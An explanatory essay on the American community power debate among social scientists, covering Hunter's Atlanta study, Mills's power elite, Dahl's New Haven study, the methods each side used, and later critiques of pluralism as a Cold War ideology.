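# The community power debate: its political stakes, its decline, and its lessons for measuring human influence

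## What was the community power debate about?

The community power debate was an argument among American sociologists and political scientists, from 1953 to about 1980, over who makes the important decisions in a town or city. One side held that a small, cohesive group, usually of business leaders, dominated local affairs. The other held that many groups shared power, that different people prevailed on different issues, and that elections kept leaders responsive. Scholars usually call the first view elitist and the second pluralist.

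Social scientists had studied towns before. Robert and Helen Lynd's two books on "Middletown" (Muncie, Indiana), published in 1929 and 1937, also described a town dominated by its business class. But according to the encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies*, the early studies dealt with power only incidentally. After 1953 power became the whole subject, and most participants took their findings as evidence about American democracy at large. Three books set the terms of the debate.

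### Hunter on Atlanta

Floyd Hunter, a former social worker who had run a welfare agency in Atlanta, returned to the city as a doctoral student in sociology to find out where its policies came from. His book *Community Power Structure* (1953) calls Atlanta "Regional City", but readers recognized the city.

G. William Domhoff of the University of California, Santa Cruz, an open partisan of Hunter's, describes Hunter's procedure in detail in *Atlanta*. Hunter first collected 175 names of leaders in business, government, civic affairs and "society" from bodies such as the Chamber of Commerce and the League of Women Voters. A panel of 14 professionals who knew the city well then picked out the top people. Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes and managed to interview 27. He asked who the most important leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and what two issues mattered most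 in the city at the time. He put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the Black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers.

Most of the people Floyd Hunter interviewed believed that only a few men held real power in Atlanta, mainly the owners, top executives and lawyers of the largest banks, department stores and other firms. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on each other's boards.

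Hunter was mainly interested in how new policies came about. Typically, a few friends would raise an idea over lunch or at a club. They tried it out on other business circles, then in one of two private discussion groups, the "49 Club" and the "101 Club". If it still looked sound, they might form a committee and plant a background story in the newspaper. Up to this point they could drop the idea quietly, and often did if they expected resistance. Only then would the Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation propose it in public. A lower tier of agencies, associations and officials then carried it out. Readers remember the book for this picture of businessmen making decisions and a political and administrative understructure implementing them.

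The answers Hunter got about the city's issues support part of that picture. Of the 26 leaders who answered, 23 named a downtown association's plan for the city's growth. Black leaders named schools and housing. What counted as a city problem depended a good deal on whom Hunter asked, and only the growth plan had an organisation of powerful men behind it.

Hunter's claim was more qualified than many later summaries suggest. He doubted that power in a city of Atlanta's size formed a single pyramid, and wrote of several pyramids instead. The banking crowd might lead on one matter and the utility crowd on another. A majority of the leaders named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important man in the city, yet 21 of the 27 would have chosen the chairman of the electricity company to head a new policy committee. The publisher made a much bolder claim in its description of the book, that a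 small, stable group is responsible for whatever the community does or fails to do, and critics mostly attacked that version.

### Mills on the nation

In *The Power Elite*, the Columbia sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) took the question to the national level. He argued that large corporations, the executive branch of the federal government, and the military had come to overshadow all other institutions in American life. Each had grown and centralised. Two or three hundred giant corporations had replaced many scattered small producers, and the army, once distrusted and kept small, had become the most expensive part of government. Decisions in any one of the three now had large effects on the other two, so the people at the top of each, whom Mills called the "power elite", had reason to act together.

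Mills argued that power belongs to positions, and that the hundred most powerful men in America would be powerless without the institutions they head. He defined the power elite as the overlapping circles of people who share decisions of at least national consequence. His examples of such decisions were dropping the atomic bombs on Japan and fighting in Korea. He placed Congress, the pressure groups, and the upper classes of towns and cities in the "middle levels of power", so most of Hunter's Atlanta businessmen would have ranked below his elite. Mills and Hunter had related theses about different places, and critics often treated them as the same.

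Mills denied he was describing a conspiracy. In his view, members of the elite were neither omnipotent nor always aware of their own power, and their decisions often had unintended results. Similar schooling and careers drew them together, as did the shared interests of the institutions they ran. They sometimes also co-ordinated deliberately, above all in war. Mills also insisted that their failure to act may matter more than the decisions they make. He did little to develop this idea, but it anticipated what later became a central issue in the debate.

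### Dahl on New Haven

In the late 1950s Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, studied New Haven, the city around his university. In *Who Governs?*, Dahl (1961) asked who actually governs an American city when nearly every adult may vote but wealth, education, social standing and access to officials are very unequal. In New Haven in 1957, the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real property.

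Dahl's answer was partly historical. Until about 1840, a small group of old families held the wealth, the education, the leading places in the church and the public offices. Dahl called these inequalities "cumulative" because a person who was ahead in one resource was ahead in the rest. Industrialists then took over the wealth. Later, politicians from immigrant families, who had neither money nor standing, won office because they were popular with voters. By the 1950s the city was still very unequal, but no single group was ahead in everything, a condition Dahl called "dispersed inequalities".

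Dahl also followed decisions on party nominations, urban redevelopment and the public schools. He counted people as having direct influence if they successfully proposed or vetoed a policy, and he found very few who did. Most citizens had only indirect influence, which worked because elected leaders kept trying to anticipate what voters would accept. He admitted that he could not measure indirect influence precisely, because leaders both respond to citizens' preferences and shape them, and direct evidence could probably not separate the two. He expected leaders to have less power to shape opinion where they disagreed and competed for support, since citizens could then hear more than one side.

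Dahl described five ways a city's leaders might co-ordinate their policies. The first was covert control by what he called the Economic Notables, which was roughly what Hunter had reported in Atlanta. Dahl rejected it for New Haven because his team had interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in the decisions, and none had hinted at a secret group. Several years of research had also turned up no clue to one. He found the other four patterns at different times or in different areas. Before 1953, for example, separate sets of leaders each ran their own field without much contact, whereas under Mayor Richard Lee the mayor's office held a broad coalition together.

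This is good evidence against a hidden committee of businessmen. It is weaker evidence on whether business strongly influenced which questions came up at all, because Dahl studied questions that had come up. He also did not claim that his result held everywhere. He wrote that some communities seemed to have fitted the pattern of covert control in the past, and that some might still.

Hunter and Dahl both found that a small number of people took the initiative on policy. They differed on whether the same people did so from one issue to the next, whether those people came from business or public office, and whether voters could restrain them.

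### Two awkward labels

The pluralists called Hunter and Mills elitists, a label neither man used for himself. Domhoff describes it as pejorative in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*. It implied that Hunter and Mills approved of the concentrated power they had found. It also linked them with Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Robert Michels, European theorists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who thought rule by elites inevitable, and two of whom held a low opinion of ordinary people. But Hunter and Mills reported concentrated power because it disappointed them, and they believed that a more equal and participatory society was possible. Mills scorned the idea that people at the top deserve to be there, and thought that people with advantages readily persuade themselves that they have earned them. In this debate, "elitist" therefore refers to someone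 who finds that an elite rules, whether or not they approve.

The pluralists had a different complaint, about what critics took "pluralism" to mean. Dahl himself wrote that New Haven had a pluralist system. According to *Community Power Studies*, some critics charged that pluralism was an ideology that made American politics look legitimate, not an explanation based on evidence. Yet Dahl had written that the end of elite rule in New Haven had not brought rule by the people, and that the city was a long way from political equality. Part of the confusion arose because the word covered both the modest claim that no small, cohesive group controls the city and the more ambitious claim that politics is open to nearly everyone who cares to take part, which needs separate evidence.

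Scholars have also called the pluralists' opponents stratificationists, neo-elitists and antipluralists, while Domhoff prefers "power structure researchers".

### Three ways to find the powerful

Much of the debate was about method. For example, a city might be deciding whether to clear a poor neighbourhood to make room for a convention centre.

Researchers using the positional method identify the powerful by listing who holds the top posts in major organisations and tracing the ties between them. They might ask, for example, which directors of the city's largest bank also sit on the housing authority's board. Mills relied heavily on this method. Pluralists objected that an official's background and career do not reveal how he will decide.

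Hunter's reputational method identifies powerful people by asking informed people who holds power. In the convention centre example, a researcher would ask whose backing the project would need before anyone dared to announce it. Pluralists objected that the choice of informants and the wording of the questions could bias the result, and that a person's reputation for power might come from newspaper publicity.

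Dahl's decisional method reconstructs particular decisions to see who got their way. For the clearance, a researcher would find out who proposed it, who tried to stop it, and whose version the council adopted. Critics objected that the method works only when there is a decision to study. If the residents had wanted better housing for years but nobody had ever put housing on the council's agenda, there would be no decision to reconstruct.

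Domhoff sums up the three methods as asking who sits, who stands out and who wins. In practice, the researchers did not separate the methods as strictly as this summary implies. Hunter asked his informants about current issues as well as about people, and Mills regarded the study of positions as only one part of the problem.

### Three phases

In *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), the political scientist Richard Merelman described the debate as one in which some scholars advance a set of assertions, others attack them, and a third group tries to rescue them.

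Hunter, Mills and their followers asserted that economic elites controlled communities and imposed their will, often covertly. The pluralists attacked the methods behind this conclusion. In 1958, Dahl complained that neither Hunter nor Mills had tested his main hypothesis against a range of specific cases, which he called "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact". The pluralists demanded proof that a supposed elite controlled actual decisions, and when they studied decisions, they mostly found shifting coalitions. Merelman wrote that many observers felt the pluralists had won.

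Writers whom Merelman called neo-elitists, chiefly the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz, revived the elitist position. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962) they argued that power has a second face, which the study of decisions cannot detect. People also exercise power when they keep an issue off the public agenda, so that no open decision on it takes place. Bachrach and Baratz called this a "nondecision". One could therefore accept everything Dahl had observed in New Haven and still suspect that a few people had determined which questions the city debated.

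Merelman's scheme is useful, but he wrote as a critic of the neo-elitists, and compared their work to an attempt to prop Humpty Dumpty back up on a better wall. He also conceded that he was simplifying when he assigned each method to one camp, since some researchers used the other camp's method. The phases also overlap. E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People*, which he placed in the third phase, came out in 1960, a year before *Who Governs?*, a work of the second.

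### Timeline

- 1953: Hunter published *Community Power Structure*, on Atlanta.
- 1956: Mills published *The Power Elite*, on the United States as a whole.
- 1958: Dahl, in "A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model", set out what a researcher would have to show to prove that a ruling elite exists.
- 1961: Dahl published *Who Governs?*, on New Haven.
- 1962–63: Bachrach and Baratz published "Two Faces of Power" and then "Decisions and Nondecisions". Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, published *Community Power and Political Theory*, a book-length attack on the elitist studies.
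- 1964: M. Kent Jennings published a new study of Atlanta, *Community Influentials*.
- 1966: John Walton compared the methods and findings of earlier studies in the *American Journal of Sociology*.
- 1968: Merelman described the three phases.
- 1970–71: Bachrach and Baratz gathered their argument into a book, *Power and Poverty*. Matthew Crenson applied the idea of nondecisions to air pollution in American cities.
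- 1976: Clarence Stone published a study of urban renewal in Atlanta that he had designed with the dispute between Hunter and Dahl in mind.
- 1978: Domhoff published a re-examination of New Haven, *Who Really Rules?*.
- 1980: Hunter published a second study of Atlanta, and Polsby brought out a new edition of his 1963 book. John Gaventa published *Power and Powerlessness*, on an Appalachian valley.

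## Why did a study of one city count as a verdict on American democracy?

Dahl studied New Haven with a general question about democracy in mind. He introduced it in the opening chapter of *Who Governs?* through the accounts of two foreign observers of the United States. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville described a society whose members were unusually equal in wealth and education. About sixty years later James Bryce found more gigantic fortunes than in any other country, though Americans still regarded one another as equals. Dahl proposed to "explore" in a single city how democracy works amid such inequality. He chose that word because he thought a study of one community could only explore the question.

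In his preface, Dahl made the bolder claim that the city "offered analogies with national politics that few other cities could provide", because its two parties were highly competitive (quoted in Domhoff, *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*). The two statements are compatible, since an analogy can suggest what to look for elsewhere without showing how common it is. But readers soon took the book to be about more than New Haven. In a 1962 review, Duane Lockard predicted that it would become a landmark of American political science "even though it deals ostensibly with one city", according to Social Science Space's *Pluralism's Ringmaster* (2014).

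Dahl's study of New Haven justifies a judgement on American democracy only if other cities work much as New Haven does, the nation works much as its cities do, and a country that works this way is democratic. Dahl offered some support for each claim but tested none of them directly.

### From New Haven to other cities

Dahl did not say that New Haven was typical. In his December 1962 review, *Democracy's Power Structure*, the sociologist Dennis Wrong noted that Dahl conceded the city was peculiar in having a long tradition of two-party competition and, in the 1950s, unusually vigorous political leadership. Dahl argued that these peculiarities made New Haven especially suitable for studying power and democratic politics in general.

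A single city with very unequal wealth and no ruling elite is enough to refute the elite theory as Dahl presented it, which held that great inequality in wealth and standing necessarily concentrates power in an elite. The city need not be typical. But New Haven was a poor choice for finding out how many American cities a business elite controls. It had two strong parties, and by Dahl's own reasoning about competition among leaders, such a city should show less domination than one in the one-party South, such as Atlanta, where Hunter had worked. Dahl and Hunter could therefore each have been right about his own city.

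Dahl also tried to use history to connect New Haven to the rest of the country. He began with the city's politics from 1784 onwards, and Wrong took him to be suggesting that other cities, and American society as a whole, had followed the same broad course. Wrong thought the "fit" between New Haven and the larger society "seems a little too neat".

Dahl's own overview of the history gives a stronger reason for doubt. He wrote that the United States as a whole started as a farming society with political resources spread fairly evenly, and that industry then concentrated them. In New Haven, which started with a small ruling group, industry dispersed political resources instead. Both might still have arrived at dispersed inequalities by the 1950s, but evidence about New Haven cannot show that the country did.

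Wrong also noted that Dahl's own position was peculiar. Dahl was a respected professor at Yale, which had significant power in the city, and Mayor Lee had once worked in Yale's administration. This gave Dahl unusual access to people in city government. Wrong did not think this invalidated the findings, and in one respect it was an advantage, since few political scientists could have followed a city's decisions so closely.

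### From cities to the nation

Dahl compared several patterns of city leadership to national politics. A mayor at the centre of a coalition reminded him of the presidencies of Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman. He likened leaders who bargain as near equals to the coalitions that control policy in Congress, particularly in the Senate. A city where separate leaders each ran their own field resembled Congress as Woodrow Wilson had described it, with almost autonomous committees. These comparisons make it plausible that similar bargaining occurs at both levels, but they do not show whose interests prevail in it or how important the matters are that never reach it.

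Mills was concerned with decisions such as the use of the atomic bomb and the war in Korea, and nothing in New Haven's party nominations, redevelopment or schools is comparable. Since Mills ranked local upper classes below his elite, he could have accepted everything Dahl reported about New Haven and kept his theory of national power. Dahl's evidence bears much more directly on Hunter, whose claims were about a city.

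A city also does not control much of what happens to it. One of New Haven's largest property owners was Olin Mathieson, a big industrial company that had bought an old local firm, the Winchester Repeating Arms Company. Such a company can decide the future of a local factory without asking anyone at City Hall. Wrong complained that Dahl concentrated on government, even though Dahl often recognised that private organisations make many decisions with broad consequences for a community, such as where to build a plant. Another critic objected that New Haven's local leaders, whoever they were, had lost influence as political control shifted to Washington and economic control to nationwide corporations. If so, the city may have been deciding less even as more people took part in its decisions.

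Later summaries dropped most of these reservations. Domhoff sums up the preface as saying that the United States is "New Haven writ large", a phrase of his own that goes further than the words he quotes from Dahl. *“Who Governs” the city?*, a post on the blog Legally Sociable, reproduces an obituary stating that Dahl had considered New Haven "an ideal microcosm for the country".

### From who decides to whether democracy works

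Even if New Haven did stand for the country, a reader would still need a standard for calling it democratic, and Dahl used at least two. In everyday language, he wrote, New Haven was a democratic community. Most adults had the right to vote, and a fairly high proportion used it. Officials counted the votes honestly, although a small number of absentee ballots were occasionally manipulated, and two parties ran rival candidates. By this standard, Dahl could have called the city a democracy without interviewing anyone, and it would have been one even if a few bankers had controlled the mayor.

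The other standard was the political equality that democratic philosophers advocate, and Dahl acknowledged that New Haven fell well short of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robert Dahl dies at 98; political scientist wrote ‘Who Governs?’* (2014), he concluded that the city was a "republic of unequal citizens", but still a republic. So the finding that no single elite ruled did not by itself establish whether the people ruled.

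Dahl claimed that citizens influence policy indirectly, because elected leaders keep in mind the "real or imagined" preferences of voters. Politicians often interpret an election as approval of a policy, and that interpretation may be wrong. Dahl thought that the elections of 1945 and 1955 had greatly influenced what New Haven's leaders did afterwards, because leaders tend to read results in this way. This is a reasonable account of how a vote can affect policy, but it is harder to establish from it that citizens got the policies they wanted.

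The evidence about citizens was also thinner for those who did not vote. *New Haven Community Study, 1959* (Dahl and Flanigan, 1984) surveyed people's interest in local politics, their contact with leaders, and whether they thought they could affect the city's problems. It drew its sample from the lists of registered voters and so intentionally underrepresented adults who did not vote. Dahl held that only a few citizens, who neither voted nor had any influential contact with voters, lacked indirect influence altogether. A sample of registered voters, though reasonable for a study of voters, provides little evidence of how many such people there were.

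Wrong thought the problem went deeper. He argued that a count of votes may decide an issue, but anyone judging whether democracy is real must also ask how the voters came to think as they do. He also wanted researchers to study people's beliefs about what would happen if someone made a certain demand. If a council member never proposes a tax because he expects the largest employer to leave, researchers have no decision to reconstruct, and perhaps nobody has ever tested whether he is right. Even so, Wrong admired the book. He thought Dahl's study of participants was a great improvement on asking people who the "big shots" were, and he praised Dahl for using his data to address the big questions of political theory.

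### What Dahl thought was at stake

Dahl explained most directly why the answer mattered when he compared the possible patterns of leadership. The hypothesis of a covert elite, he wrote, "logically leads to a certain pessimism about popular government". If elected officials merely serve the upper classes, people cannot expect much from peaceful reform. Change would have to come either gradually from outside politics, for example from new industrial techniques, or from a revolution led by people who cannot win elections. But if elected leaders have power of their own, reformers and even radicals can win office peacefully and use government to redistribute wealth, education and influence.

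Whether businessmen control the mayor matters for democracy because, if they do, voting for a different mayor changes little. But Dahl's two routes out of elite rule leave out strikes, boycotts and lawsuits, which may make a dominant group give way without anybody seizing the state. In 1965 Jack Minnis of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organisation, wrote a pamphlet on power structures. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Floyd Hunter, and a Half-Century of Power Structure Research*, reports that activists used it to find out which Northern companies, especially banks, had money in segregationist businesses in the South, and so which ones to picket. They believed that power was concentrated, and they used that belief to decide where to apply pressure.

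Dahl also asked whether Americans' widespread belief in democracy and equality affected how their political system worked. He called this belief the "American Creed", a phrase he borrowed from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. He cited a survey of several hundred registered voters in two cities, in which at least 96 per cent agreed that democracy is the best form of government and that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. If an elite ran everything from behind the scenes, the creed would be largely for show. In New Haven, Dahl found that leaders often surrounded their decisions with "democratic ceremonials", which he thought had some real effect on who had influence.

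Besides the danger of elite rule, Dahl considered a theory that European intellectuals had proposed to explain modern dictatorships after the Nazis destroyed the German Republic. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset had set it out earlier in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930). According to this theory, industry and the growth of cities break up the old class structure and leave behind a mass of people with no secure place in society, who are eager to attach themselves to any leader who flatters them. The leader caters to their tastes and uses their loyalty to crush the opposition. The more these people destroy, the more they depend on a strong leader. Dahl thought the theory concerned mainly European conditions but was too plausible to ignore.

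New Haven therefore served as a test of two pessimistic theories. According to the elite theory, ordinary people have too little influence, while according to the mass theory, their influence is dangerous, at least once they have lost their ties to other groups. Dahl remarked that anyone with a superficial knowledge of the city could argue persuasively for either theory, or for any of the more hopeful ones he listed. A reader who mainly feared the masses might not have minded learning that few people in New Haven took a direct part in decisions, and critics of pluralism later emphasized this.

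### How much of this was about the Cold War?

In the 1950s Americans commonly contrasted their government with the Soviet one, largely by pointing to competing parties, a free press and the right to organise. A finding that a few men ruled behind these institutions would weaken that contrast. Soviet specialists on the United States also asked who ruled America and how the rulers stayed in power. The answer "a small elite" therefore had a Cold War meaning, even if the person giving it did not intend one.

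Mills did intend it, up to a point. His elite included the heads of the military, and he took his main examples of its decisions from war. In *C. Wright Mills's The Power Elite*, the historian John Summers describes the America in which Mills's book appeared as full of anxiety and political fear. He writes that Mills traced the country's uneasiness to the over-organisation of society rather than to the struggle against communism.

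Dahl wrote much less about it. The opening chapter of *Who Governs?* mentions Nazism and modern dictatorship but not the Soviet Union, and when he described a revolutionary seizure of the state, he named no country or party. He had seen the consequences of dictatorship, having led an infantry platoon into Germany and then, according to Mayhew's *Robert Dahl* (2024), served in an army unit that was removing Nazis from German banking. This experience plausibly influenced his interest in how democracies survive, but it does not show that he designed the New Haven study to defend the United States against Soviet criticism.

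The "end of ideology" thesis, which the sociologist Daniel Bell did the most to popularise, was also part of the setting. Bell argued that Marxism and the other sweeping ideologies of the nineteenth century had lost their hold on Western intellectuals, who now broadly agreed on a welfare state, a mixed economy and political pluralism. If Bell was right, politics was now mostly bargaining over particulars, which is also what the pluralists reported from New Haven. Mills attacked the thesis in his 1960 "Letter to the New Left". Bell's picture resembles Dahl's, but this does not establish that either man's conclusions depended on the other's.

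### The reception of *The Power Elite*

Reviewers in 1956 treated Mills's book as a judgement on the country, and most of them disliked the judgement. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote in the *New York Post* that he looked forward to Mills giving up the prophet's robes and going back to sociology. Adolf Berle, a lawyer who had advised Roosevelt, found "an uncomfortable degree of truth" in the book but called it "an angry cartoon". Summers reports that liberals could not believe a book on American power said so little about the Supreme Court, while conservatives dismissed it as a symptom of left-wing psychology. *Time*'s sarcastically titled review, "The Big Bad Americans", placed Mills among sociologists who suffer from an occupational disease and turn into "hectoring critics".

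Some of the criticism was more careful. Wrong, who later reviewed Dahl, called the book an uneven mixture of journalism, sociology and moral indignation. Calvin Woodard, in the *Louisiana Law Review*, worried that readers would answer Mills's more prejudicial assertions and neglect his formidable research. Judging by how much of the debate was about Mills's tone, he was largely right. The conservative charge of leftism comes closest to a Cold War argument against the book, but most of these objections would have made sense in any decade.

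The clearest documentary link between Mills's book and the Cold War is the Russian translation published in the Soviet Union in 1959. Its introduction warned readers that Mills criticized bourgeois liberalism but still sympathized with it and placed his hopes in it. Fidel Castro and Che Guevara also debated the book.

Marxists outside the Soviet Union also criticized Mills. George Novack, an American Trotskyist who published as William F. Warde, objected in 1960 that Mills saw the United States and the Soviet Union as increasingly alike and ruled by similar bureaucratic elites. Novack thought the two countries were moving apart. He also thought Mills explained American policy too much by the outlook of the people in charge, when the real cause was capitalists' interest in protecting their profits. Mills's theory favored neither system, so it was of limited use to either side in the Cold War,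 although its critics could make it sound like an academic version of the Soviet view of America.

The book still reached readers. Stanley Aronowitz, in *A Mills Revival?*, describes Mills as a public intellectual who often got a hearing in the mainstream press despite his grating message. Many people also learned from hostile reviews in *Time* and the *New York Times* that Mills had claimed America was not much of a democracy. *Who Governs?* was received more warmly. It won a prize as the best political science book of its year, and Domhoff, no admirer, counts it among the most widely cited books in the social sciences for the next two decades.

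### Who paid for the research?

University presses published the three books that set the terms of the debate: North Carolina published Hunter, Oxford published Mills, and Yale published Dahl. The research funding is more complicated, and much of the argument about it concerns the Ford Foundation.

Ford's Behavioral Sciences Program disbursed around $24 million between 1951 and 1957, according to Emily Hauptmann in *The Constitution of Behavioralism*. The program's staff were openly committed to steering the social sciences in a behavioral direction, towards theories that researchers can test on what people observably do. In a later article, *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science* (2012), Hauptmann used the archives of Ford and of the University of California, Berkeley, one of its main grantees, to argue that the program gave behavioralism its form and sped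 up its rise when few political scientists supported it. She acknowledged that the Rockefeller Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Russell Sage Foundation and several federal agencies also paid for such work.

Dahl's connection to this money is real but partly indirect. CASBS's *Robert A. Dahl* lists him as a fellow of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford in 1955–56, shortly after Ford founded it, and includes *Who Governs?* among his books. The archive record of the 1959 survey names Dahl and Flanigan as principal investigators but gives no funder. The fellowship does not show that Ford paid for the New Haven fieldwork, still less that a sponsor wanted the city to turn out pluralist.

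*Ford Foundation and Social Control*, an article in the radical magazine *Science for the People*, drew a stronger conclusion. It put Ford's spending on the behavioral sciences at over $23 million, more than any other institution had invested, and argued that this gave the foundation tremendous leverage over the field. The article linked this to an effort to replace the classical theory of democracy, which had come to seem outdated. Money on that scale surely affected which methods young political scientists learned and which projects they could afford. It is less clear that it affected their findings, since a researcher who counts decisions can still find that businessmen win most of them. But the behavioral approach did favor the study of open decisions, with the blind spot that Bachrach and Baratz pointed out.

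### What later writers inferred

Domhoff has given the most detailed argument that Dahl was defending a view of American democracy from the beginning. In *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science* (2007), he treats Dahl's article "The Concept of Power" (1957) as the start of a counterattack. The article is mostly an abstract definition of power, but late in it Dahl criticises an important study of power in a community for failing to compare people's influence across a range of issues. He names neither the author nor the title, but Domhoff recognises Hunter's book. A year later Dahl criticised Hunter and Mills by name. Domhoff concludes that Dahl correctly saw their work as an attack on the belief that the United States was as democratic as most political scientists claimed.

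Domhoff also describes reasoning that ran from the nation to the city. Most political scientists, he says, found Hunter's account of Atlanta implausible in advance, because they believed that a country with competing parties, a free press and a right to organise could not have a ruling elite. If he is right, many of Dahl's readers already believed the conclusion about the nation and took New Haven as an illustration of it, which would explain why they worried so little about the gaps in the inference. But Domhoff was a leading participant on the other side, and he was describing his opponents' assumptions about fifty years later.

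The dates and content of Dahl's articles support Domhoff's claim that Dahl was answering Hunter and Mills, but they do not show whether he was also answering the Soviet Union. Mills had Cold War readers, as the Russian edition and the arguments among Marxists show. Dahl's connection to the Cold War is an interpretation, based mainly on when he wrote and how others could use his conclusions.

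## Was pluralism a defence of the American system in the Cold War?

In the mid-1960s several scholars, most of them on the left, argued that pluralism defended the American system. They accused the pluralists of being biased, of producing a theory that protected the existing order whether or not they meant it to, and of getting the facts about American cities wrong. People on both sides often treated these as one accusation, but each needs different evidence.

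Todd Gitlin, a former president of Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the student New Left, published "Local Pluralism as Theory and Ideology" in the summer of 1965. As the title indicates, the core of the charge was that pluralism was an ideology as well as a theory of local politics that could be true or false. By "ideology" the critics meant a set of beliefs that makes a social order look fair or natural, and that people may hold on to for that reason even when the evidence is poor.

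In the same issue of *Studies on the Left*, Shin'ya Ono wrote that an elected official may rule out a whole range of policies because he takes the existing economy as given. Nobody from a bank has telephoned him, and he may not notice that he has ruled anything out. Ono thought that the downtown businessmen had still exercised power over him. If Ono was right, Dahl's method of reconstructing decisions would miss that power.

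Ono also praised *The Power Elite* as the strongest criticism of the pluralist picture. Yet according to *The Political and Intellectual Origins of New Political Science* (2017), a sympathetic history of the critics, he agreed with Dahl that claims about power must be testable and that Mills had partly failed to meet this requirement. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), Wolfinger cited Gitlin and Ono as "explicitly leftist writers" influenced by Bachrach and Baratz. The description is fair, but it is not evidence about whether officials behave as Ono described.

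### Walker's argument

Jack Walker made the most influential academic statement of the case in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966), published in the *American Political Science Review*. The title is confusing because the pluralists had called Hunter and Mills elitists for describing a ruling elite, and Walker now applied the word to the pluralists. He meant that they thought democracy depended more on competing leaders than on active citizens, a view that later writers called "democratic elitism".

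Walker started from what he called the classical theory of democracy, which took the New England town meeting as its model. Under this theory, citizens inform themselves, discuss public questions and decide them by majority vote, and officials carry out the result. He stressed that the purpose was the citizens' own development. He quoted John Stuart Mill, who thought the first question about any political institution was how far it fostered good qualities in the people who lived under it. The theory was meant as a set of prescriptions, not as a description of any government.

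By the 1950s researchers had good evidence that few citizens were as informed or active as the theory required. Several political scientists concluded that the theory was unrealistic and set out to revise it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had already suggested a replacement in 1942, defining democracy as a method for reaching decisions in which people gain the power to decide by competing for votes. Under this definition most citizens need only vote now and then, and otherwise have the indirect influence that Dahl described in New Haven.

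The revisers then had to explain what kept such a system stable. If most people know and care little about politics, something other than their vigilance must protect free elections and free speech. David Truman, a leading student of interest groups, had once thought that unorganised citizens would rise up if leaders broke the basic rules, but by 1959 he relied instead on a consensus among leaders. V. O. Key and Dahl reached similar conclusions. On this view, leaders owe their positions to democratic procedures and so have reason to defend them.

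Some writers went further, arguing that a stable democracy needs a good deal of apathy because uninformed people entering politics in large numbers could wreck the restrained competition among leaders. Lester Milbrath wanted moralists to keep urging citizens to take part, though he neither wanted nor expected large numbers to do so. He thought the urging would remind leaders that everyone had the right to participate.

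Walker argued that the theorists had turned a description into a standard. Suppose that two-thirds of a city's adults stay at home at every election. Under the classical theory this is a failure, and someone should find out why they don't vote. Under the revised theory the city is a democracy as long as rival candidates compete, and the low turnout may even help explain its stability. Residents therefore have no grounds for complaint under the revised theory.

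Walker warned that political scientists who only wanted to explain behaviour better might become "sophisticated apologists for the existing political order". He did not claim that anyone had intended this or that a sponsor had asked for it. His argument also has a weakness, because a researcher can find that apathy makes a country stable without approving of apathy, unless he also values stability above participation. Walker therefore needed passages in which researchers showed that preference. Milbrath's is a good one, but Walker had fewer than his general statements suggest.

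In the second half of the article, Walker discussed research, including Nelson Polsby's claim that it was a mistake to assume that quiet citizens, especially poor ones, had grievances they did not express. Walker replied that the history of violence against Black Americans who tried to vote made it absurd to read their silence as satisfaction. He also noted that turnout was lower than in the nineteenth century, although the population was much better educated, so apathy could hardly be a fixed trait of ordinary people.

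Walker thought the revised theory had led his colleagues to overlook social movements, which he considered a major source of new policy. Without them he found it hard to explain how a system that frustrated even strong leaders had produced Social Security, the labour law of 1935 or the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Among the titles of articles in the *Review* from 1906 to 1963, he found one with the word "violence" and none with "force", against forty-nine on the reorganisation of government and twenty-four on civil service reform. Titles are a crude measure, but the imbalance is large. Most of that period came before the pluralist community studies, so the imbalance is better evidence about the habits of the whole discipline than about Dahl.

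### Bachrach and the Caucus

Peter Bachrach, who had introduced the idea of the nondecision with Baratz, extended the criticism in a short book, *The Theory of Democratic Elitism* (1967). According to a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, he identified distrust of the "common man" as the core of elitist politics. This objection differs from Walker's point about standards. Inferring from low turnout that people could not take part competently requires an added assumption about human nature, since they may also stay away because experience has taught them that taking part is useless.

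In *Antielitism Revisited*, the Italian political theorist Giovanni Sartori, who opposed these critics, credited Bachrach's "little book" with launching the label. Polsby (1967), a leading pluralist, reviewed the book briefly in the *American Political Science Review*. The same journal had already given the critics a hearing. It published "Two Faces of Power" in 1962, an attack on behavioral research by the political theorist Christian Bay in 1965, and then Walker, so Polsby's review doesn't by itself show that the establishment was shutting them out.

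At the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in Chicago in September 1967, some members brought resolutions on public issues such as the Vietnam War. Officials blocked the resolutions by citing an article of the association's constitution that barred it from taking positions on public policy. Only the platform had microphones. Within 36 hours dissenters had founded the Caucus for a New Political Science, with about 225 members. They resolved that the association had consistently failed to study the great crises of the day, or the inherent weaknesses of the American political system, "in a radically critical spirit".

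A year later the Caucus had more than 500 members, about 4 per cent of the association. In 1969 it ran candidates for the association's offices, which nobody had contested before. Bay won 33 per cent of the vote for president, and in 1970 Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations who opposed the war, won 43 per cent. Many members clearly wanted some change, but a vote for Morgenthau was not necessarily a vote against pluralism.

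The Caucus's most useful contribution on community power was an essay by Michael Parenti in *An End to Political Science* (1970), a collection of Caucus papers. Parenti found what he called a double standard in *Who Governs?* and in Polsby's work. Polsby had argued that to prove an economic elite controlled a city government, a researcher would have to show that the elite regularly gave orders that officials carried out, regularly blocked policies it disliked, or put its own people in office. New Haven's businessmen mostly failed these tests, and Polsby concluded that there was no scientific ground for calling them powerful.

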